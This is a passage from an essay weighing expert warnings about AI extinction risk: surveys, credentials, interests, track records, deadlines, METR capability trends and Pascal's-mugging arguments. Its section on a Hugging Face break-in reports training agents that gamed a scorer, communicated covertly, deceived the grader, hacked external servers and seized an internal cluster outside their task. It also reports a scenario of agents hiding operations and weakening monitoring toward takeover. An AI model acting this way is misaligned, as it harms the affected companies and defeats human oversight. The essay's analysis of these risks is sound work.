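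The Delphi study gives the most alarming figures, but it concerns much smaller disasters. Its experts rated each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their ratings, over three rounds. The later answers are less independent than the first, although Goldman would still give weight to someone who agrees after looking for flaws in a colleague's argument. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The swarm in Amodei's warning would qualify through its financial losses even if it killed no one. On average, the panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities", such as deception and cyber-offence, if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. With practical safeguards, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe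 all these figures as summaries of belief, and say that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

Asking experts to rank their worries gives yet another picture. In a survey that Nature covered in April 2026, reportedly only 3% of AI scientists named extinction as their top worry. When the Delphi panel chose their top three concerns, even the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, reached only 26.8%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Neither result conflicts with a median estimate of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, because a researcher can think extinction has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance that she regards as certain.

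### Credentials

Goldman defines an expert in the strong sense as someone with many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, for someone who knows the evidence and the state of the debate but may be wrong on the main question. People on both sides of the AI dispute are experts in the weak sense. To identify experts in the strong sense, one would already have to know who is right about extinction.

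Narayanan and Kapoor argued in September 2026 that people who forecast extinction have no special knowledge of it. Knowing how to train a neural network does not obviously make someone good at predicting what societies, armies and laboratories will do with one. Expertise of any kind may also help less than people expect when the evidence is thin. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites studies in which experts judging under uncertainty did not do significantly better than novices, or even than chance, and had the same biases as novices.

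The surveys give some support to this view. In the latest AI Impacts round, researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they said 2098, which is 56 years later for nearly the same event. Many researchers also know little about the arguments for extinction risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of 111 AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis behind much of the fear, and that the least concerned were also the least familiar with such concepts. This weakens their reassurance, though their lack of concern may explain the unfamiliarity, since people who find a worry silly don't read up on it.

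The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI researchers do know about some parts of a forecast of extinction. They know how training rewards deception, how often agents break out of test environments, and how capable the next model is likely to be. Some also see models months before the public does. An engineer can know that a seal will fail in the cold without having a theory of spaceflight disasters. But whether a failure of control would kill everyone also depends on things researchers know less about, such as how governments would respond or how an AI would get past Xing's laboratory problems. So an AI expert deserves much more trust when saying that we can't reliably control these systems than when saying that the chance of extinction is 10%, or that it is zero.

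### Interests

Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. By that pattern, we would expect AI companies and their staff to play down the danger of their products.

Critics say AI companies benefit from warnings that their products are dangerous. A system that might end the world sounds powerful, which helps a company that is about to sell shares to the public, and strict licensing would hurt small rivals more than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. In a 2023 editorial, Nature argued that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The companies are thus accused both of wanting regulation and of avoiding it. These charges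 are in tension, but both could be true if a company wanted rules about distant dangers in place of rules about present ones.

Self-interest plausibly explains part of what company heads say, and they have lost little by saying it so far. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. But self-interest does not explain the behavior of people who leave. NDTV reported that Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his equity had vested. Jon Benton, who left the same company shortly before him, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Self-interest also does not explain warnings from people with no product to sell. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the 2023 statement on extinction deserves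 to be taken seriously partly because many of the experts who signed it are independent of the industry.

A sacrifice shows that someone means what they say, but they can still be mistaken. Academics have interests too. Goldman notes that a whole research community may overstate its evidence to attract money, which outsiders will find hard to detect. Safety research gets much of its funding from people who think the danger is serious, and the field attracts researchers who already think so.

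The non-profit Palisade Research's filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have this problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found people through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

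People who dismiss the danger have at least as much at stake. Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers train on, and a pause would reduce its orders. LeCun has long promoted a different approach to AI and would gain standing if the field abandoned the current one. Researchers who study present harms compete with the extinction debate for money and attention. Goldman thinks that experts' interests help a novice choose between them only when one side is clearly more compromised. In this dispute, interests are mainly a reason to give less weight to company executives, whether they warn of the danger or dismiss it, and more weight to people who work at universities or research institutes, such as Bengio and Russell on one side and Narayanan and Kapoor on the other.

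### Track records

Goldman thinks that past success may be the best evidence of expertise a novice can get. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only a specialist can assess it now, but on the day anyone there can check it by looking up. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude that they know something about the subject.

Forecasters can't build a track record on extinction, because no one would be left to confirm a correct forecast, and survival would not refute an estimate like Hinton's. A novice can check nearer predictions by the same people, and AI researchers have not done well at these. In the 2016 survey, they put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. By the end of 2024 the date had moved to 2042, so in eight years the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 18. The repeated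 revisions toward earlier dates suggest that researchers used to underestimate the pace, but don't show that the newest date is right. The deadline for Amodei's warning about agents able to seize the internet is September 2027, though his use of "could" will leave room for argument about whether it came true.

### How much proof to demand

People still have to decide how sure they must be before acting on testimony that does well on some of these tests and badly on others. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. Accepting or rejecting a claim always carries some chance of error, and how much evidence to demand depends on how bad the error would be. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies the idea to AI, without using the term, in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, his reply to the Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price is hardly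 neutral, since he directed a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, but his argument does not depend on his neutrality.

He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas to show that the standard of proof depends on which error would be worse. Emergency rooms treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because their priority is to avoid convicting innocent ones.

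In a simple model, ignoring a true warning leads to a loss L, heeding a false one leads to a loss c, and heeding a true one leads to no loss. If p is the probability that the warning is true, heeding it has the lower expected loss when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p is greater than c / (c + L). If L is nine times c, heeding the warning is better when it is more than 10% likely to be true. If L is 99 times c, the threshold falls to 1%.

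Price's main historical case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, had failed in the cold. Engineers at Thiokol, the supplier, had warned managers in a memo six months earlier. The day before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous, and their managers at first recommended a delay. One NASA official said he was "appalled", and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

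The officials treated the warning as a nuisance from people who wanted too much certainty. Price thinks that Nature made a similar mistake when it called the fears about AI "fearmongering" and questioned the motives of those who voiced them. He concedes that the cases differ. Boisjoly's team worked on the seals whose failure they predicted, while nobody has built the AI system that people fear. NASA and Thiokol also had procedures for hearing the engineers, though these failed, and in 2023 AI had no equivalent. Another weakness of the comparison is that people tell Boisjoly's story because he was right.

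An expert who predicts a disaster that never comes may lose her reputation, and people will take her next warning less seriously, but if she stays silent before a real disaster, she can share the blame with everyone else. This is a reason to expect too few warnings, and to take an unpopular one more seriously than a popular one. By the autumn of 2026, more than a thousand employees and the heads of several companies were on record, so an insider risked much less by joining in, and each new warning was weaker evidence of how strongly its author believed it. Experts can also protect their reputations with vague wording, such as a "could" without a date.

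Price suggests a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species, taken from commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. NASA's management aimed for only one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. Price's limit seems too strict to be useful. Airlines know their accident rate because they have flown so many times, and nobody could show that a new technology meets the standard before trying it. Price anticipates the related objection that his rule would let anyone forbid anything by describing a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. But those probabilities come from the experts, so his reply depends on how reliable the experts are.

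His argument works better against people who dismiss the danger than in favour of any particular remedy. Dismissing the danger requires great confidence, and the spread of answers in the surveys gives little ground for it. But a drastic measure can also be a mistake. If a ban were needless and hard to undo, c in the formula would be large, and by Douglas's reasoning, imposing the ban would require more evidence than investigating the danger.

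## Testing the claim that time is running out

People who want a drastic measure before the evidence is complete usually say there is no time to collect more. They may mean that the harm is near, that the last chance to prevent it is near, or that preparation takes so long that it must begin now. Suppose a tanker will hit a reef in an hour and needs forty minutes to stop. The last chance to prevent the collision is twenty minutes away. If the crew need twenty minutes to get the engines ready to reverse, they have to start preparing at once.

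### Who sets which deadline

In Toronto, Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and "meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months", according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026).

Hinton gave his best-known deadline at a closed briefing in September 2026, when someone asked him how long members of Congress had to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he answered, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). The last chance to act could pass years before anyone dies, so his answer is consistent with the decade he accepted on *Newsnight*. He told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed down. That explains his worry, but not why a law passed in the second year would come too late.

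In November Hinton said that he used to scare people by telling them AI might become smarter than us within ten years, and that Christiano's lectures had now scared him with talk of 18 months. He planned to pass this on to European Union leaders, whom he addressed in Dublin on 13 November. Hinton got the 18-month figure from Christiano, so hearing it from both men does not provide two independent estimates. Hinton was also talking about when AI becomes smarter than people, not when it harms them.

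The claim about preparation is less dramatic and easier to defend. Christiano relies on it when he argues for slowing down now to prepare for a sharper slowdown later. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. A person could support that bill even if they expect no takeover before 2050, because these controls are only useful if they are in place before an emergency.

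### How fast AI systems are improving

Much of the evidence for short deadlines comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It gives models tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. METR's older tasks and test software had given 165 days for the same period, or a little under fivefold a year. The new version raised the estimated horizon for GPT-5 by 55% and cut those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. A deadline based on this trend therefore depends a good deal on which tasks METR chose.

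METR's method assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian, the statistician who criticised Wang's post, dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty hardly changes as tasks lengthen from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the curve exaggerates how much models improved while their horizons were between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range the assumption nearly holds, so his finding casts less doubt on the progress of current models, which work on longer tasks. Fithian has no obvious motive to play down the trend, since he wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately, as Common Dreams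 reported.

METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that takes judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. It works much less well for decisions such as which research direction to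 pursue, because it may take years to find out who was right. Recursive self-improvement without people would need AI systems to make such decisions well.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's curve is misleading even for ordinary research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares it with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the tasks AI can complete there are much shorter than the curve would predict. The gap is also widening at OpenAI, where the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the curve implied.

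His data cover a few months at two companies, and he says Anthropic has not released figures of similar quality. The data are good evidence that AI won't replace whole research teams as soon as the curve suggests. But an AI that fails at long, messy projects can still speed up research by doing the short, well-defined parts.

People who accept the curve still disagree about how fast it will keep rising. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, puts growth at roughly tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because part of it came from spending a rising share of computing power on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and that share can't rise forever. Most AI researchers also seem to expect a longer wait than Christiano does. The latest AI Impacts survey gives a date of 2042, but that is for machines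 outperforming people at every task, which is more demanding than taking over, and the researchers answered before any of the incidents of 2026.

### AI's share of AI research

The shortest deadlines are based on the assumption that AI will speed up its own development, and until recently outsiders had only the companies' claims that this was happening. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its training data, its computing use and the results of unreleased models, and interview its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. The speed-up was 1.9 times on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark index that Anthropic uses. METR attributed about 80% of the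 acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own figures because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. In September Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which did not establish a doubling, and it later reported 1.7. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

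METR admits that the study has a serious weakness. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR thinks it could also be underestimating future progress if AI takes over more of the research. METR gave almost no weight to the most striking number, which came from informal polls in which staff said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

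Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But if the pace of progress doubled once and stayed there, ten years of progress would still take five. To shorten ten years to one, the pace has to keep rising, so each improvement in AI must speed up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study and says it is not confident. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. This evidence makes a short deadline more plausible than it was a year ago, but it doesn't show that the deadline is a year away.

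### The Hugging Face break-in

The other evidence for urgency comes from the incidents of 2026. Many people treat them as warning shots, meaning limited but real events that suggest a much larger one is possible. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is by far the best documented.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training discovered in May that they could leave each other notes in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. They also used the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant the May activity was. They rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the notes, and resumed testing.

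On 8 July OpenAI began a new round of a difficult hacking test with tens of thousands of agents. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks rebuilt the message board, and about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They soon found a general way to get the right answers by cheating. However, they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check their methods, so they organised large projects to deceive it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Several wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task but went ahead anyway.

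The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. The agents then turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. Neither intrusion improved their scores. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down.

The incident confirms part of Christiano's account of how agents could go wrong. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that helped to produce the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. The incident also shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale without a person telling them to, and that some will gather passwords and access because these might be useful later, roughly as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But the agents were working toward a passing grade. Nothing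 in METR's findings suggests that they planned to gain lasting power over people, and the investigation did not cover whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances.

OpenAI had also tested the agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The contents page of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists a claim that its normal safeguards would have detected the activity. Even if that is true, companies will keep weakening safeguards in tests to learn what a model can do.

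METR's account has limits too. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised, though the cases METR found were small trials and easy to spot.

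Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a much stronger conclusion in her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain power as people hand over more of the work. She doubts there will be another warning this clear, because later agents could cover their tracks better and companies could hide the problem.

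There is no agreed scale for the distance to a takeover, so Cotra's 50% is best read as a measure of her surprise. A reader of the essay listed possible means of seizing power, from engineered viruses to robots, and thought that most would not be available within six months. That doesn't contradict Cotra, because her six months apply only to the hidden operation. She sets no date for the later steps, and each would give people some chance to notice.

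### The argument from later checkpoints

Those opportunities are the basis of an old reply to warnings about AI, that people will have several chances to stop before anything terrible happens. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets this out as a formal argument. A dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints: people would have to build it, let it control the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons, and be unable to switch it off. On this argument, people can prevent the catastrophe because they can intervene at each checkpoint.

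They build this from remarks by several critics. Pinker's version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and so would want to preserve them until machines could run the entire economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mostly because of what people might do with it.)

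Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence are close to worthless, because such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into weapons facilities and keep copies of itself in many places. This is persuasive, but partly because a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything they might try. The case for checkpoints is stronger with the less capable systems that will come first, since Hugging Face cut off the July agents and OpenAI stopped its tests.

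They find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but it works only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and can agree not to. The events of 2026 give little reason to expect that people will recognise the danger. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", and more than seven weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that ended the tests. On agreement, Swoboda and colleagues point out that no company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. OpenAI did delay some training after the break-in, which is a small improvement, but the checkpoint would require the whole industry to stop before an accident happens.

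The argument's conclusion is also only that people can prevent the catastrophe, not that they will. Waiting is reasonable only if a later checkpoint would be nearly as good a time to act as the present one.

### Acting now or waiting a year

A simple model shows how much less effective later action must be before waiting becomes a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, in which case the loss would be 100. Acting now costs 1 and halves the risk. Waiting a year reveals for certain whether the danger is real, but reduces the effectiveness of action by a fraction w. If w is 0, action works as well after a year as it does now, and if w is 1, it no longer works at all.

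If a government acts now, it pays 1 and still faces a 10% chance of losing 50:

Expected loss from acting now = 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6

If it waits, it pays only if the danger turns out to be real, but its action is then weaker:

Expected loss from waiting = 0.1 × (1 + 50 + 50w) = 5.1 + 5w

Acting now is better when 5.1 + 5w is more than 6, which means w is more than 0.18. Waiting has a 90% chance of avoiding the cost of action, which is worth 0.9. More generally, let p be the probability, c the cost, L the loss and e the share of the risk that prompt action removes. Acting now is better when w is greater than c(1 − p) / (p × e × L), provided that it is also better than never acting.

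| Probability of danger | Cost of acting | Act now if w is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 1 | Never |
| 10% | 3 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 5 | Never |

If the probability is 1%, acting now costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 0.5. If instead the cost is 5, the expected loss prevented equals the cost. In both cases it is better to wait, however quickly the chance to act is disappearing. So a short deadline alone can't justify a measure, and the same deadline may support a cheap measure but count against an expensive one.

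The value of w depends on all three meanings of "imminent". Suppose a real danger is equally likely to strike in each of the next ten years, and a measure works immediately. A year's delay then loses one year of protection out of ten, so w is 0.1 and the government should wait. If the danger is spread over three years, as Christiano's warning might suggest, w is about 0.33 and the government should act. But if the danger is spread over ten years and the measure takes five years to set up, it can protect only the last five. A year's delay loses one of those five, so w is 0.2, just enough to favour starting now. So someone who rejects Christiano's timetable can still have a good reason to hurry if the measure takes a long time to set up.

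Assuming that a year reveals the truth favors waiting. If the year instead provides a test that is right 95% of the time, whether or not the danger is real, the threshold for w falls to about 0.13. With a test that is right 80% of the time, waiting is never better than acting now. A reassuring result would lower the probability from 10% to about 2.7%, and the action would still be worth taking if the delay hadn't weakened it much. The government would do the same thing whatever the test showed, so it would gain nothing by waiting. Irving, who doesn't expect his own estimate to narrow in time, should expect to learn very little from such a year.

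The model also understates the case for waiting by assuming that a later measure can only be weaker. Before July 2026 few people would have thought to write rules against agents leaving notes for each other in a package store. If regulators learn over a year what to regulate, late action could be better than early action, and w would be negative. A government also doesn't have to choose between one big measure now and the same measure in a year. A working off switch costs little and makes a later intervention more effective, which lowers w, making it safer to delay drastic action.

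### Missed deadlines and false alarms

If a warning sets a short deadline and the deadline passes quietly, people may ignore the next warning. Research on natural disasters suggests that this sometimes happens. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States kill and injure more people in areas where more of the earlier warnings were false alarms. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents threatened by two hurricanes in 1996 and found that a false alarm for the first had little effect on who left for the second. AI warnings differ from tornado and hurricane warnings because people have never seen the disaster happen and can judge the danger only from the warnings.

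Critics of AI safety often say that its supporters have already raised false alarms. Some of the examples are demands for regulation rather than predictions. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10^23 calculations, a level that a freely available Meta model had already passed. That threshold looks much too low now, but the group hadn't predicted that such models would cause a disaster. The 2023 letter asking for a pause didn't give a date for a disaster either. Forecasters have also been wrong in both directions. Mowshowitz says that research at Anthropic is speeding up several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff, while Naam says that the same scenario greatly overestimated the real tasks AI can complete.

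When a deadline passes quietly, it should count more against a confident warning than a tentative one. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that Christiano's account is right, and takes his "high risk" to mean a 50% chance of a takeover within three years. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, the probability that he was right falls to about 5%. In the model above, this would double the threshold for acting at once, from 0.18 to 0.36. If the account had implied only a 10% chance of a takeover in those years, the probability that he was right would fall only to about 9%, and the listener would be wrong to treat the quiet years as a refutation.

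Hinton's year is harder to check because he was talking about the chance to prevent the harm, so people will still be alive when it ends in September 2027 whether he was right or wrong. Critics will probably count it as a false alarm anyway. If he then gives it one more year, he will seem to be moving the deadline, and if he says it is too late, he gives people no reason to act. Cotra's six months end sooner, around the end of February, but her prediction is about agents that hide, so a company that finds nothing by then won't have shown that she was wrong.

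## Weighing a small chance of an enormous loss

How much we can reasonably sacrifice for a measure depends on the size of the loss it might prevent. The simplest calculation for extinction counts only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. If a measure lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%, it saves 80 million lives in expectation, meaning on average across all possible outcomes. In 90 cases out of 100 humanity would have survived anyway, in nine it dies out despite the measure, and in one the measure saves everyone.

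*In defense of fanaticism*, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2020), cites a 2019 estimate that donors to one malaria charity prevent the death of a young child for every $3,710 they give. At that price, saving 80 million lives would cost about $300 billion. No charity could save that many lives at that price, so a government that paid more than $300 billion to lower the risk by one percentage point could still be spending its money well.

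A percentage point is easy to confuse with a percentage of the risk. A measure that removes 1% of a 10% risk lowers it only to 9.9%, which saves 8 million lives in expectation. If the whole risk were 0.1%, eliminating it would save the same expected number. These numbers are large and don't depend on unusual moral assumptions, but people can reasonably dispute the size of the risk and how far a given measure would lower it.

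### Counting future generations

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argues that this calculation leaves out nearly all of the loss. He quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. Today, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and extinction would add only 80 million deaths. Parfit still thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because extinction would also end human history, which might otherwise last another billion years.

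Bostrom puts a number on that future. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10^16 of them. One millionth of one percentage point is 10^−8, so lowering the chance of extinction by that much is worth

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

or 100 million. A millionth of a percentage point is now worth more than a whole percentage point was when only the living counted.

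He also gives a far larger figure, 10^52 lives, for a future in which computers run human-like minds across the reachable universe. Even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10^20 lives, but his numbers multiply out to 10^30. The error doesn't weaken his argument, which is a little worrying, because if an error by a factor of ten billion doesn't change a conclusion, better evidence about the risk probably won't either.

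To get these numbers, Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who thinks morality is about making people's lives go well, and that nobody has a duty to create more people, will reject this. Bostrom draws only a rule of thumb from the numbers, that people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He says the rule is not absolute because people have other moral ends.

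### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

If a huge value can make up for any tiny probability, it seems anyone could justify anything. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that the infinite reward of heaven makes it worth believing in God even if God is unlikely to exist. In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will use magic the next day to give him extra days of happy life.

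*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes the calculation, in which Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make handing it over a fair bet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal can therefore expect to gain 100 days in exchange for one, and he admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics.

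Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of the mugging that involves no magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a free pint, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that any everyday action will affect it. If 10^16 lives are at stake, an action with a one in 10^15 chance of preventing extinction saves ten lives in expectation, which far outweighs the price of a pint.

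Philosophers call the view behind these cases fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the view that, however tiny the probability, a chance of a large enough finite prize is better than the certainty of a modest good. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 on saving one person from malaria for certain, or on research with a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. He intuitively favors saving the person, but he thinks rejecting fanaticism commits people to even stranger views.

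Suppose a donor can save one life for certain, or 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999. The gamble seems clearly better. It seems better still to give up another millionth of that probability for a vastly larger number of lives, and so on. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each option is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. To avoid this result, the donor has to say that at some point no number of lives, however large, makes up for a slightly smaller chance of saving them.

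Wilkinson concedes that many people would rather say that than accept fanaticism, so he adds other arguments. One is against a common way to avoid fanaticism, which is to say that extra lives count for less and less as the total value in the world grows, up to some limit. The total includes people who died long ago, so a donor choosing between two charities might first have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson's later paper *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of this argument against newer objections.

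He also distrusts the intuition against tiny chances because people are bad at judging them. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of being a false positive as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Another philosopher, Bradley Monton, objects that maximising expected value reliably gives good results only over many repetitions, while people live once. Wilkinson answers that in moral matters, many people making separate choices provide the repetitions. This seems a reasonable defence of small donations to causes that are unlikely to succeed, but it works much less well for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Governments would make that choice once or a few times, so the gains and losses would have little chance to average out.

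### Why a 10% warning is different

None of this is a reason to dismiss Hinton's 10%. People insure their houses against much smaller probabilities, and each percentage point of risk that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. A critic can say that the 10% is badly supported, but that is an objection to the evidence, and comparing Hinton to the mugger doesn't strengthen it.

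Critics would also struggle to show that the risk is as small as the mugger's odds. Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a tiny probability, most of the risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a critic calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction from AI, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning is seriously flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the critic's figure.

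Even if the danger is large, the chance that a particular measure works can be tiny. Suppose a campaigner's letter has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a law that lowers the risk by one percentage point. Counting only people alive today, the letter saves 0.08 lives in expectation, which is a lot for an afternoon's work. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the case for working on such causes is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. The comparison is fair if enough letters could plausibly get the law passed, just as enough votes decide an election.

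But some measures would almost certainly achieve nothing even with wide support, such as a ban that no government was willing to enforce. If such a ban has one chance in a trillion of preventing extinction, it saves an average of less than a hundredth of a life if we count only people alive today, and 10,000 lives by Bostrom's count. Anyone who cites those 10,000 lives to defend the ban is using the mugger's argument. They also have to show that the ban doesn't have an equally small chance of causing extinction, for instance by starting a war, and nobody can compare two probabilities that small.

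### What saving one century is worth

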